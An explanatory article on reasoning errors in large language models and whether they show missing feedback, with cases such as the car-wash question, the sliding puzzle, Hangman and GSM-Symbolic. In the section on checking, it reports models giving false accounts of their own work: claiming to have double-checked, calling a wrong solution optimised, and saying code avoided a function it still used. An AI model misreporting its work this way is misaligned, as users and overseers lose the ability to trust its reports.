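# Reasoning errors in large language models that people would not make, and whether they show that feedback is missing

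## How does a language model reason, and where could feedback enter?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes which word or word fragment is likely to follow the text so far, adds one, and repeats. Such programs now prove theorems and write software, but they also make mistakes that people find hard to reconcile with those abilities. A step in their reasoning may contradict the one before it, or their answer may change when only the wording of the question has changed. A common explanation is that the models lack feedback, a way for the results of their processing to return and correct it. Whether the mistakes support this explanation depends on what "feedback" means, and people use the word in at least four ways.

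A question that spread on social media in February 2026 illustrates these mistakes. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up test of 53 models, in which only five answered correctly on every repeat. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an answer that began by calling the question trickier than it sounds but still recommended walking. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 still picked the workable option in only 47 percent of samples on similar questions in which an object has to be at the destination.

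Models of the same period are very good at mathematics. When the research organisation Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a set of advanced problems, in December 2024, models solved about 2 percent of it. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable had reached 90 percent, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled 2 of 68 open conjectures, one by a proof and one by a counterexample. Yet Claude Fable 5 solved only 3.5 percent of the 85 visual exercises in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), such as counting tangled loops, while three people averaged 96.1 percent. That gap may come mostly from how the model processes images, so it is weaker evidence about reasoning than the car wash example, which gives all the necessary information in one sentence.

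In the best models, such slips are now intermittent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents Google DeepMind's test of elementary questions, which are grouped into families of four close variants. Given four attempts, the top five models could solve every family. The leading model was right every time on 92.4 percent of the families. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) identifies that model as GPT-6.2 Astra. On the remaining families, it has the ability but doesn't use it consistently. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) similarly distinguishes plain inability from performance that looks adequate but fails under small changes. An explanation based on missing feedback has to account for both kinds of failure.

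### One forward pass

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It first converts each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Every later step is arithmetic on these vectors.

Most current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in one vector per token and outputs a revised version of each, which becomes the next layer's input. Within a layer, a mechanism called attention scores the text up to each position for relevance and mixes in information from the places that score highly. A further step then transforms each vector separately. In the car-wash question, attention gives the final position access to both "50 metres" and "wash my car". How much weight each gets depends on what the network learned in training.

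One run of the network from input to prediction, through all its layers in order, is a forward pass. Write h(t, l) for the vector at position t after layer l. Then

h(t, l) = F_l( h(1, l−1), h(2, l−1), …, h(t, l−1) ),

where F_l is the computation that layer l performs. Everything on the right-hand side comes from the layer below, at the same position or an earlier one. Information therefore moves up the stack and forward along the text, and never down.

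After the final layer, the network turns the last vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program usually draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, which is one reason the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next.

### Writing one token at a time

After drawing a token, the program appends it to the text and runs another forward pass on the longer text. A paragraph of two hundred tokens takes two hundred passes. The tokens the model has already written become part of its input, and it processes them the same way as the user's words.

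In *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) asked Google's Gemini 3 (Fast) to think of a number between 1 and 100 and to reply to guesses only with "higher", "lower" or "you got it". It replied "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and then "higher" to 70, but no number is both below 41 and above 70. The model had not written down a secret number. Mozer and colleagues point out that it could still have played correctly by choosing each reply to fit its earlier ones, which were all in its input.

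The remedy is to let the model write the number down. A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer and can read back. For 17 × 24, it might contain 17 × 20 = 340, then 17 × 4 = 68, then the sum, 408. Each partial result enters the next forward pass at the first layer, so every layer can work on it. This lets the model split a problem that is too long for one pass into a series of shorter problems. A reasoning model is a model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering.

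In the guessing game, even this was not enough. The "Thinking" version of Gemini 3 chose 42 in its chain of thought and correctly answered "lower" to a guess of 60. When the user then guessed 42, the model again answered "lower". Mozer and colleagues note that the chosen number was still in the input at that point. These are single transcripts, and other models may have been trained to avoid this particular failure, so the transcripts don't show how often it happens. They do show that a model can contradict a relevant fact that it wrote itself and that is still in its input.

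### How training shapes the network

The network's weights are the numbers that determine what each layer does, and training sets them in stages. The first stage, pretraining, uses an enormous body of existing text. At every position, the network predicts the next token, and the training program compares the prediction with the token that actually follows and adjusts the weights to make that token more probable.

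Teacher forcing means training a model to predict each next token from the correct preceding text, not from its own output. Even if the model predicts the wrong tenth word, it is given the correct one before predicting the eleventh.

Models are trained this way because it is fast. The whole text exists in advance, so the network can process all its positions in parallel and learn from thousands of predictions in one pass. During generation, the output doesn't exist yet, so the model must produce it one token at a time. Some researchers suspect that this difference makes models rely too much on what they have already written.

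In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model writes its own complete answers, a grader scores them, and training raises the probability of the token sequences that scored well. The grader may be a program that compares the final number with a known solution, or another model that imitates human ratings. In one widely used method, group relative policy optimisation, the model answers the same question several times, and training raises the probability of the answers that scored above the group's average. Wu and colleagues count this method among the sources of recent gains in reasoning.

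### Four things that "feedback" can mean

Layer feedback is a connection that carries information from a later layer back to an earlier one. An ordinary transformer has none, in training or in use, as the formula for h(t, l) shows. Attention reaches back to earlier tokens, but at those tokens it still draws only on the layer immediately below. Backpropagation, the procedure that works out how to adjust the weights, sends an error signal from the last layer to the first, but it runs only in training, and it changes the weights for future passes without revising anything in the current one. Mozer and colleagues argue that the lack of layer feedback makes it hard for a transformer to keep track of a changing situation.

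In the token loop, each token the model writes becomes part of its next input. Every transformer that generates text has this loop, and a chain of thought uses it at length. The loop is absent in pretraining with teacher forcing, because the next input comes from the training text regardless of what the model predicted. The loop also carries little information per step. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one token carries at most about 17 bits, while the vector that produced it holds thousands of numbers. Information the model does not write down does not pass through the loop, although attention can still read the vectors stored at earlier positions from the layers above them.

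A model learns from consequences when the results of its own outputs change its weights. Pretraining corrects the model's prediction of each token, but never shows it where its own wrong token would have led. Reinforcement learning does train the model on the results of its outputs. One explanation that Song and colleagues collect is that language models learn passively from text, without the feedback from experience through which people acquire basic cognitive skills. That describes pretraining well, but is less true of a reasoning model that has written out answers to many problems and had each one graded. A model's weights normally stay fixed once it is in use, so a user who points out a mistake changes the text of that conversation but not the weights.

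Outside checks are tests that the network does not perform itself, such as running code, submitting a proof to a proof checker or asking a person. They belong to the software around the model, and the same network can work with or without them. *The Endless Exam* (2026) reports scores with and without tools that allow such checks, on tasks where the goal is to find a mathematical object as good as the best one known. One task is to find large cap sets, which are sets of points with no three in a line. In nine dimensions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reached 74 percent of the best published result without tools and matched it with them. In ten dimensions, tools raised its score from zero to 92 percent. Tools let a model search as well as check, so the gain cannot be attributed entirely to checking. Checks also do not supply ideas. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, the 66 attempts in which GPT-6 Astra did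 not settle a conjecture all reached the spending limit without a submission that passed verification.

| Kind of feedback | In pretraining | In reinforcement learning | When answering a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer feedback | No | No | No |
| Token loop | No | Yes | Yes |
| Learning from consequences | No | Yes | No |
| Outside checks | No | Often, as the grader | Only with suitable tools |

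So any language model has feedback while it is generating text. The ordinary design has no layer feedback, but that is a much narrower claim than saying it has no feedback at all.

### A loop need not stabilise anything

People who propose feedback to fix these errors usually have in mind something like a thermostat. A thermostat measures a room's temperature and turns the heating on when the room is colder than the setting and off when it is warmer, so departures from the setting tend to shrink. If the wires were swapped so that warmth turned the heating on, the device would still measure the room and act on the measurement. The feedback loop would still be complete, but a room slightly above the setting would get steadily hotter.

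A process is self-stabilising if it shrinks a small error as it runs. Suppose a process starts with an error of 0.1 and each round multiplies the error by r, so that after n rounds it is 0.1 × rⁿ. Five rounds reduce the error to about 0.003 if r = 0.5 and increase it to about 0.25 if r = 1.2, while r = 1 leaves it unchanged. This process is therefore self-stabilising if r is less than 1.

Long reasoning is also difficult because new errors can enter at any step. Suppose each round multiplies the existing error by r and then adds a fresh error of 0.1. With r = 0.5, the total levels off at 0.2, where each round removes as much error as it adds. With r = 1, the total grows by 0.1 every round, and with r = 1.2 it grows by more each round. A process can therefore run for a very long time with a modest error rate only if it shrinks its existing errors rather than just preserving them. Errors in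 an argument are not really single quantities that can be multiplied, so we should not expect to measure r for a language model. The example is still useful for showing that a process can have a loop without correcting its errors.

The token loop does not by itself guarantee that errors are corrected. A false statement in a chain of thought returns to the model as input, and whether the next step repairs it or builds on it depends on what the network has learned to do with such text. Sometimes the model writes that something is wrong and carries on anyway. Wu and colleagues tested twelve models on 1,145 requests that rest on an impossible premise, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. On 44 percent of them, GLM-5.1 noted the problem in its response but still went along with the request. The researchers selected the requests because they provoke failures, so the figure does not measure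 how often this happens in everyday use.

The other kinds of feedback can go wrong in the same way. Reinforcement learning with a poor grader strengthens the mistakes the grader misses, and a connection from a late layer to an early one could strengthen a wrong interpretation as easily as correct it. A single error also doesn't show which kind of feedback was missing or misused. The advice to walk to the car wash might come from a network that cannot pass a late conclusion back to its early layers, or from training that never exposed the model to the consequences of its own mistakes. It might also come from a strong learned association between short distances and walking, which would exist with or without a feedback loop. The question is therefore which of the four kinds of feedback, if any, the errors show to be missing.

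## What do inconsistent multi-step answers look like?

Researchers can use contradictions to detect errors without knowing the right answer. If a model gives two different results for the same sum, at least one is wrong. *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs* (Chen, Phang and colleagues, 2023) defines a model as self-consistent if it gives equivalent answers to questions that ask for the same thing. In symbols, g(p) ~ g(q) whenever p ~ q, where g(p) is the model's answer to question p and ~ means "is equivalent to".

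A narrower version, compositional consistency, applies across the steps of a problem. Take (2 × 3) + (6 / 2). If a model answers 6 when asked for 2 × 3 alone, the tester substitutes that answer and asks for 6 + (6 / 2). A compositionally consistent model gives the same final result for the original and simplified expressions. In mid-2023, GPT-4 did this less than half the time on randomly generated expressions with numbers up to 999. In 90 percent of the arithmetic inconsistencies that Chen and colleagues found across their models, the model had solved the smaller part correctly. They also tested hypothetical consistency, which is whether a model can predict what it would write in another context. GPT-4 identified its own continuation of a dialogue from five options up to 59.9 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

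Those models had to answer directly. A model that writes a chain of thought can write down the 6 and read it back, so the old figures are weak evidence about current systems. The cases below are more puzzling, because in most of them the model had written out its steps or had the relevant facts in its context.

### Losing track of the pieces

*Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (Kaj Sotala, April 2025) describes a sliding puzzle that five leading models failed to solve. The board has nine squares and holds six named pieces. A piece can move into an empty square directly beside, above or below it, and the task is to reach the target in as few moves as possible.

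```
Start                        Target

Sun     Leaf     –           Snake   Star    Flower
Bell    Snake    Star        –       Sun     –
–       Flower   –           Leaf    –       Bell
```

A legal solution might begin by moving Bell down into the empty corner, then Snake left into Bell's old square. After every move, the board still has six pieces, each in its own square.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using its extended thinking mode, broke these rules at its seventh move. With the squares numbered 1 to 9, row by row, Snake was in square 6, at the right-hand end of the middle row, and Flower was next to it in square 5. Claude wrote that Snake moves left, to position 6. The direction contradicts the destination, because moving left from square 6 leads to square 5. Neither move was possible, since Flower was in square 5 and Snake was already in square 6. In Claude's next diagram, Snake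 had disappeared. Claude then described Snake as moving up, but it reappeared in its old place, and Star was missing. When Star came back, Snake disappeared again.

This is a failure of state tracking, which means keeping an up-to-date representation of a situation as it changes. Writing the board down did not prevent it. Once a diagram leaves out Snake, the model's input contains two incompatible boards, and its next step can be based on either. DeepSeek R1, o3-mini, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 did not do much better. Each moved a piece diagonally at some point. Sotala saw a similar error when writing fiction with Claude. A character left her jacket in a closet with an object in its pocket, but later in the scene she touched the object in her pocket.

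### Secrets that nobody kept

Sometimes the model loses a fact because the surrounding software deletes it. This may have happened in the number-guessing game, where the "Thinking" version of Gemini 3 answered "lower" when the user guessed its own number, 42. Mozer and colleagues think the number was still in the model's input, but according to *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026), chat interfaces commonly discard the hidden reasoning after each reply. In November 2025, Baldelli and colleagues asked Gemini 3 to host a game of Hangman, in which the host picks a secret word and the player guesses its letters. The summary of its reasoning showed that it chose GALAXY. When the user guessed the letter A, the next summary gave the word as JUNGLE, and Gemini replied that there was no A.

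If the interface had also deleted the 42, Gemini's answer was reasonable. The visible conversation established only that the number was below 60, and a model picking a new number could easily pick one below 42. The transcript doesn't show which account is right. The "Fast" version's contradiction is harder to excuse, because the conflicting replies were all in the visible conversation.

Baldelli and colleagues also prove that a host who sees only the visible conversation cannot guarantee to stick to one secret word while keeping it hidden. Suppose the game so far fits both "galaxy" and "jungle", and the player guesses A. The correct reply is yes if the secret is "galaxy" and no if it is "jungle". The host sees the same text in both cases, so it is equally likely to say yes in each, which cannot be right for both words. Such a host can still keep its public replies compatible with one another.

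To measure this, the researchers had four open-weight models host 50 games each. After four turns, they copied the conversation into several branches. They asked for the secret word in one branch, and in the others asked whether it was a particular word, using five candidates that all fitted the game so far. A model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and rejected the rest. The table gives the percentage of Hangman games passed.

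| Model | Hidden reasoning deleted | Hidden reasoning kept | Short private notes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 94 | 76 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12 | 82 | 98 |
| Qwen3 32B | 4 | 94 | 92 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12 | 98 | 100 |

The network is the same in every column, so most of these failures come from a gap in the token loop. The model writes the secret in its reasoning, but the software does not include that reasoning in the model's later input. This is a kind of missing feedback, but a programmer can fix it without changing the network's layers. Failures that remain when the reasoning is kept, such as the 18 percent of games that GPT-OSS 120B failed, are more likely to be real self-contradictions, although that figure may include games in which the model revealed the word too early. Keeping the reasoning helped less in a second task, where the model played a patient with a secret illness.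 Qwen3 32B improved only from 12 to 16 percent there, and it tended strongly to reveal the illness.

### Facts that are in the text but go unused

In other cases the model clearly had the fact it needed. Mozer and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash about Fred, who took the day off, pulled out his fishing pole and drove to the bank. The model advised against wearing sandals at a river bank. When asked whether Fred would find a cash machine at this bank, it said this was highly likely. Each answer makes sense for one meaning of "bank", but together they are inconsistent, and the model did not acknowledge that it had switched meanings. Mozer and colleagues note that it sometimes answered correctly and that newer models make this error much less often.

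Sotala had a similar experience with a story set on a planet where most people were hundreds or thousands of years old. The scene was about a young character whose age Sotala had stated. Claude repeatedly followed the general description of the planet instead and gave this character decades or centuries of experience, in one case only about 1,000 tokens after the character's age was mentioned.

The same thing happened over a series of tic-tac-toe games. A player quoted by Sotala repeatedly beat OpenAI's o1 in a single chat by setting up a fork, a position with two threats of which the opponent can block only one. The lost games were still in the conversation and were all o1 had to learn from, but it made poor use of them. When the player urged it to try something new, it seemed to vary its moves at random, and some attempts were mirror images of ones that had already failed. In the last game,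 it resigned when it was one move from winning.

### The same task in several messages

Single transcripts cannot show how common such errors are. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured a related problem by splitting complete tasks into pieces and revealing one piece per message. In one task, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long it takes to have 60. If the melting is mentioned last, a model that answers before then will calculate 60 / 20 = 3 hours. Melting removes 8 snowballs an hour, leaving a gain of 12, so the correct answer is 5 hours and the model has to abandon a result it has already written.

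The researchers tested 15 models on 600 tasks of six types, including programming, database queries and arithmetic. They ran each task ten times in each format, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. Splitting a task across several messages lowered the average score by 39 percent. When the same pieces arrived together in one message, models kept about 95 percent of their original score, so the rewording explained little of the drop. Scores for the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek R1 fell about as much as those for the other models.

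Laban and colleagues separate the loss into two components. Aptitude is a model's score at the 90th percentile of its runs on a task, and unreliability is the gap between its 90th and 10th percentile scores. In split conversations, aptitude fell by 16 percent and unreliability rose by 112 percent, so the models kept most of their performance on good runs but did much worse on bad ones.

The cause of the drop is disputed. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes it to a misunderstanding between user and model about what the user wants, not to a lack of capability. This fits the snowball example, where the model would be answering a question that the user had not finished asking. But it cannot be the whole explanation. Laban and colleagues also tested ending the split conversation with a message that restated every piece. GPT-4o scored 76.6, up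 from 59.1 without the restatement, but it scored 90.9 when given the same list with no conversation before it. The restatement and the list both gave the model the complete request, so something in the earlier conversation was still lowering its score.

The model's own earlier replies may cause some of these errors. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, replayed finished conversations with the user's messages unchanged but replaced every earlier model reply with the word "Acknowledged". On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these reversals are probably chance, since repeating an identical edit three times gave the same kind of result in only 43 of 60 cases. The average effect was small but positive, and it did not depend on shortening the conversation. In a subset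 of 264 conversations, placeholder replies padded to the original length helped as much as short ones.

The effect also varied by task. Removing earlier replies raised scores by 22 points out of 100 on calls to software tools but lowered them by 13 on programming, presumably because programming depends on the code written so far. The token loop carries both useful work and mistakes back to the model, so cutting it doesn't work as a general remedy.

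The problem is smaller in newer models, but it persists. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that Laban's team had retested models from GPT-5 onward and found an average loss of 33 percent, though some models lost only 10 to 20 percent on Python tasks. All five models that Li and colleagues tested also did worse in split conversations, by 14 points (GPT-5.6 Luna) to 22 points (Qwen3-14B). These tests used simulated users who revealed facts on a schedule. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' questions and found that GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, but follow-up questions may be harder.

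### Checking in words without checking

Claude's chain of thought indicated that it had double-checked the moves several times before presenting its solution to the sliding puzzle. When Sotala asked about move 7, Claude noticed that Snake was already in square 6. Its chain of thought again indicated that it had rethought the whole solution more than once, but the corrected version moved Snake left into the middle square, which Flower still occupied.

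GPT-4.5 moved the pieces around until they matched the target, then described its solution as "carefully reasoned and optimized" and gave the minimum as 30 moves. The true minimum is 15. Sun, Snake and Star are each 2 horizontal or vertical steps from their targets, and Leaf, Bell and Flower are each 3, for a total of 15. A move brings one piece at most one step closer, so no solution can be shorter, and a commenter on Sotala's post found a legal 15-move solution. Each legal move changes the total distance by exactly one, so getting from 15 to 0 takes an odd number of moves, and no legal solution can have 30. GPT-4.5 must have miscounted or made an illegal move, and one diagonal move would be enough to explain the even number.

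Software repairs can fail in the same way. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, whom Sotala quotes, gave o1 an error message saying that a function called ChatCompletion was out of date. Twice o1 returned code that still used the function, along with a statement that the new code avoided it. When pressed again, it invented a replacement function that does not exist. It probably did so because its training data came from before the change, but missing knowledge cannot explain the false statements, because the function was in the code o1 had just written. Sotala had similar trouble with Claude Sonnet 3.6, which repeatedly reported finding a bug in short programs it had written and offered changes that did not fix it, after which Sotala found the bug in ten minutes.

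A model can write "I have double-checked this" without having compared anything, because it predicts that statement the same way it predicts the rest of its text. A real check needs a comparison that could reveal an error, such as counting the pieces after each move.

### Knowing a method and not using it

Sotala then changed the order of the questions, asking Claude how one would find the shortest solution to a puzzle of this kind before showing it the puzzle. Claude named a suitable algorithm. When Sotala sent the two boards in the next message, Claude wrote and ran a program that found the 15-move solution. The weights and the puzzle were the same as before, but the general question had led Claude to choose a method before it started moving pieces.

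Commenters reported that o1 and o3 solved the puzzle by writing a breadth-first search. Such a program lists every position reachable in one move, then every position reachable in two, and so on until the target appears, so the first solution it finds is a shortest one. Six pieces on nine squares have only 60,480 possible positions, few enough for a computer to search easily. These successes show that the models could identify which part of the work to give to a program, but not that they had learned to keep track of the pieces, because the program did that.

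### A missing ability, or an unreliable one?

Sotala was certain that a little training would teach a language model any one of these tasks, so the argument does not depend on the tasks being hard for models. The models had already trained on an enormous amount of related material, and Sotala argued that this should have been enough for tasks that, in many cases, an elementary school child could do. Since it was not enough, Sotala concluded that the models must lack some general ability to recognize how a problem differs from familiar ones. Without that ability, they would also fail at the truly new problems that a general intelligence has to handle.

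On this view, a model retrieves the closest familiar pattern and fills in the details. When asked how two federal agents might investigate an uncooperative hospital, Claude suggested that they pose as health inspectors. Characters in undercover stories often do this, but these agents had their own legal powers, so they did not need a disguise. When Sotala pointed this out, Claude agreed at once.

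Later success on the same tasks would therefore prove nothing to Sotala, because developers may have trained for them. This is fair, but it makes the argument hard to test, because failures on a fixed list of puzzles would support it while successes wouldn't count against it. A better test would be how often models fail at newly invented simple tasks, and whether that rate falls from one generation to the next. Sotala did name some things that would count as evidence, such as larger models generalising better again, and predicted that models would produce few novel results. Results from AI mathematics have since made that prediction out of date. Sotala also soon became much less confident that reasoning models would leave the picture unchanged.

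The main objection is that a model can have an ability even if it uses it unreliably. One commenter pointed out that the evidence could not distinguish an architecture that is incapable of such reasoning from one that does it unreliably and is improving. Several of the cases favour the second reading. Claude solved the puzzle after one preliminary question and recognised the flaw in the hospital plan as soon as Sotala mentioned it. The measurements by Laban and colleagues also support this reading, since performance fell much less in good runs than in bad ones. Sotala's collection also can't show how often models fail, because it consists of failures that people found surprising, and nobody counted how often the same models got similar things right.

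Still, someone who can apply a method only when reminded of it lacks something, even if they know the method. In long tasks, it also matters less in practice whether a model lacks a method or fails to apply it. A model that gets each step right 98 percent of the time will complete 50 steps without a mistake about 36 percent of the time, if the errors are independent and it never corrects one.

The objection limits what these errors can show about feedback. A connection missing from a network is missing on every run, including successful ones. If the same network fails at a puzzle and then solves it after one extra question, the missing connection cannot by itself explain the failure. At most it makes failure more likely, and the explanation must also include how the wording of the request affected the result.

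## Why does a change of wording change the answer?

If the person in the car-wash question wanted a coffee from a café 50 metres away instead of a clean car, walking would be the right answer. The two questions have nearly the same surface form, meaning the wording, names, numbers, order and layout of a problem as opposed to its logical content. The answers differ because only the trip to the car wash requires the car.

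The mistake may come from associations the model has learned between typical wordings and typical answers, rather than from missing feedback. In pretraining, a network learns which words tend to follow which. Advice about whether to walk or drive a very short distance nearly always recommends walking, so "walk" is a likely continuation of a question in this form, and the purpose of the trip may have too little influence to change that. If so, the model should do well where the typical answer is right and worse where it is wrong, even if both problems take the same number of steps. A missing feedback connection gives no reason to expect this pattern.

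### New names, new numbers and a useless clause

The best-known test of this idea is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, October 2024). It is based on GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems that may have leaked into the training data of many models. The researchers turned 100 of these problems into templates, with blanks for the names and numbers and conditions that keep the answers sensible, such as requiring a whole number of people. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 new versions of the same 100-question test. They then tested 25 models, giving each one eight solved examples first and having it write out its steps.

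They also made some problems longer. In the basic version of one question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs 6 + 25 = $31. The longest version lowers the rate to $0.30 after 25 minutes and adds a 25 percent discount on bills over $10. The same call then costs 6 + 7.50 + 10.50 = $24, or $18 after the discount. A separate set, GSM-NoOp, adds a clause that doesn't affect the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

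| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing only the names made little difference, and changing the numbers made more. Extra clauses usually require extra work, so the fourth column is weak evidence about the effect of wording. The last column is more striking because the required calculation stays the same.

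In one GSM-NoOp problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double Friday's number, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. How many kiwis does he have? Sunday's harvest is 2 × 44 = 88, and the total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, since the smaller kiwis still count. Both o1-mini and the much weaker Llama3-8B correctly calculated the 88, but then subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the training data contained similar problems in which such a clause did require subtraction, for instance because five of the fruits were rotten.

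They concluded that the models were matching patterns instead of reasoning. Two disputes followed, over whether the smaller drops were real and whether the supposedly useless clauses were in fact irrelevant.

### Chance, or a reasonable reading?

A model that gets 85 percent of such questions right in the long run will often score anywhere from 78 to 92 on a given set of 100, but the original analysis treated each model's score on the original questions as exact. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, ICLR Blogposts, 2025) allowed for chance in both sets of scores, and the drops were no longer statistically significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that this follows from the critics' assumptions but do not share those assumptions. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) found a significant drop in 8 of 20 models. In several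 cases, larger numbers in the new questions explained part or all of the drop. Only two of the models seemed to rely purely on learned patterns.

The irrelevant clause lowered GPT-4o's score from 94.9 to 63.1, a fall that chance cannot explain. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) offers another explanation. Apple, where most of the researchers worked, had not released the GSM-NoOp questions, so the replication used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 945 new ones. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 all did much worse on them, as models had in 2024. But many of the clauses were not clearly irrelevant. One stated that three of a basketball player's baskets were later confirmed as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which plausibly changes the total. GPT-5.5 audited the clauses and classified only 117 as truly irrelevant, such as a discount on orders larger than the one in the question. On those,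 the models lost at most two points, a drop indistinguishable from zero.

This seriously weakens the 2024 conclusion, especially as GPT-4o was one of the original models. The audit also has weaknesses. Two auditing models agreed poorly on which clauses to keep (12 percent in one case, 36 percent in the other), although the drop disappeared with either selection. A language model may also label as ambiguous the same clauses that mislead language models. Some of the errors published in 2024 are hard to excuse. In one problem, Liam buys 24 erasers that now cost $6.75 each, 10 notebooks at $11 each and a ream of paper at $19, and the task is to find what he should pay now if prices were 10 percent lower last year. The answer is $162 + $110 + $19 = $291. The reasoning model o1-preview took off 10 percent and answered $261.90.

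The explanation given in the replication is that a solver can reasonably assume that a questioner mentions a fact because it matters. But that assumption is itself a learned association, since nearly every number in a school problem is needed for the answer. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave models eight solved problems in which the extra clause made no difference. A solver making a sensible guess, rather than following a rigid habit, should have learned from these to ignore the extra clause in the next problem. Llama-3-8B did no better than before, and a Phi-3 model did slightly worse. Habit therefore seems the better description, at least for small models of that period.

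### Where newer models stand

In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) changed the same 100 questions in seven ways and to different degrees, producing 4,473 tests. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, weighted so that heavily altered questions count for more than lightly altered ones.

| Change to the question | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi4-mini |
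|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Rewording | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1 | 74.0 | 69.2 | 56.1 |

The two stronger models, neither of them among the newest, barely reacted to rewording or irrelevant sentences, but they struggled with problems that look ordinary and rest on an impossible premise. Three of the four models flagged only 7 to 8 percent of these problems, and otherwise did the arithmetic and returned a number. Phi4-mini, the weakest at arithmetic, flagged 47 percent. Golsefid had instructed the models to return a number, which may have pushed them towards answering, but they still declined more than 90 percent of questions that left out essential information. The association account would predict trouble with impossible premises, because they leave the familiar calculation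 intact, whereas a missing number leaves a gap in it.

Results vary more on harder problems. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 transformations to problems from the AIME, an American competition for strong school students. Replacing words with others of similar meaning had little effect on any model's accuracy. Across all 13 transformations, many of which scramble or re-encode the text, GPT-5.4 lost 3 percent of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8 percent, but Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52 percent. General ability therefore does not guarantee robustness. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) also found that leading models did worse on olympiad-style problems after changes such as renaming the variables or putting the same mathematics in a new setting.

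Having the model write a program for a computer to run does not help much. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) compared ways of solving the GSM-Symbolic questions, and this method was the least robust to changed names and numbers. It prevents arithmetic slips, but those were already rare on these problems. If the model misreads the kiwi problem and writes a subtraction, the program still returns the wrong answer, 185.

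### Likely answers and unlikely ones

If a model has learned to predict text, it should be better at producing common text than rare text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression*, tested this on tasks where the likelihood of the answer should not matter. One task was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "cat" becomes "png". The same mechanical procedure decodes any message, whether or not it makes sense. GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of messages correctly when the hidden sentence was likely and 13 percent when it was unlikely.

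A short calculation shows how this can happen. For a given input, the probability of an output is proportional to

P(input | output) × P(output),

where the first factor measures how well the output fits the coded message and the second measures how common the output is as text. For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every wrong output, so the second has no influence. Now suppose the decoder is shaky, and the message fits the correct but rare word only five times as well as a wrong but common one. If the common word is 20 times as frequent, it wins by 20 to 5, and a model that draws words by probability will choose it 80 percent of the time. A person reading bad handwriting does much the same, and usually benefits from it.

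The same effect appeared when GPT-4 had to reverse a list of words. It succeeded 97 percent of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53 percent when it was not. GPT-4 also did better on common tasks than on similar rare ones. It handled ciphers that shift letters by 13 places much better than those that shift them by 12, and a shift of 13 is over 100 times more common online. It could calculate (9/5)x + 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but struggled with a similar formula that has no familiar use. In a counting example, it was right when the answer was 30 and wrong when it was 29, which occurs much less often in text.

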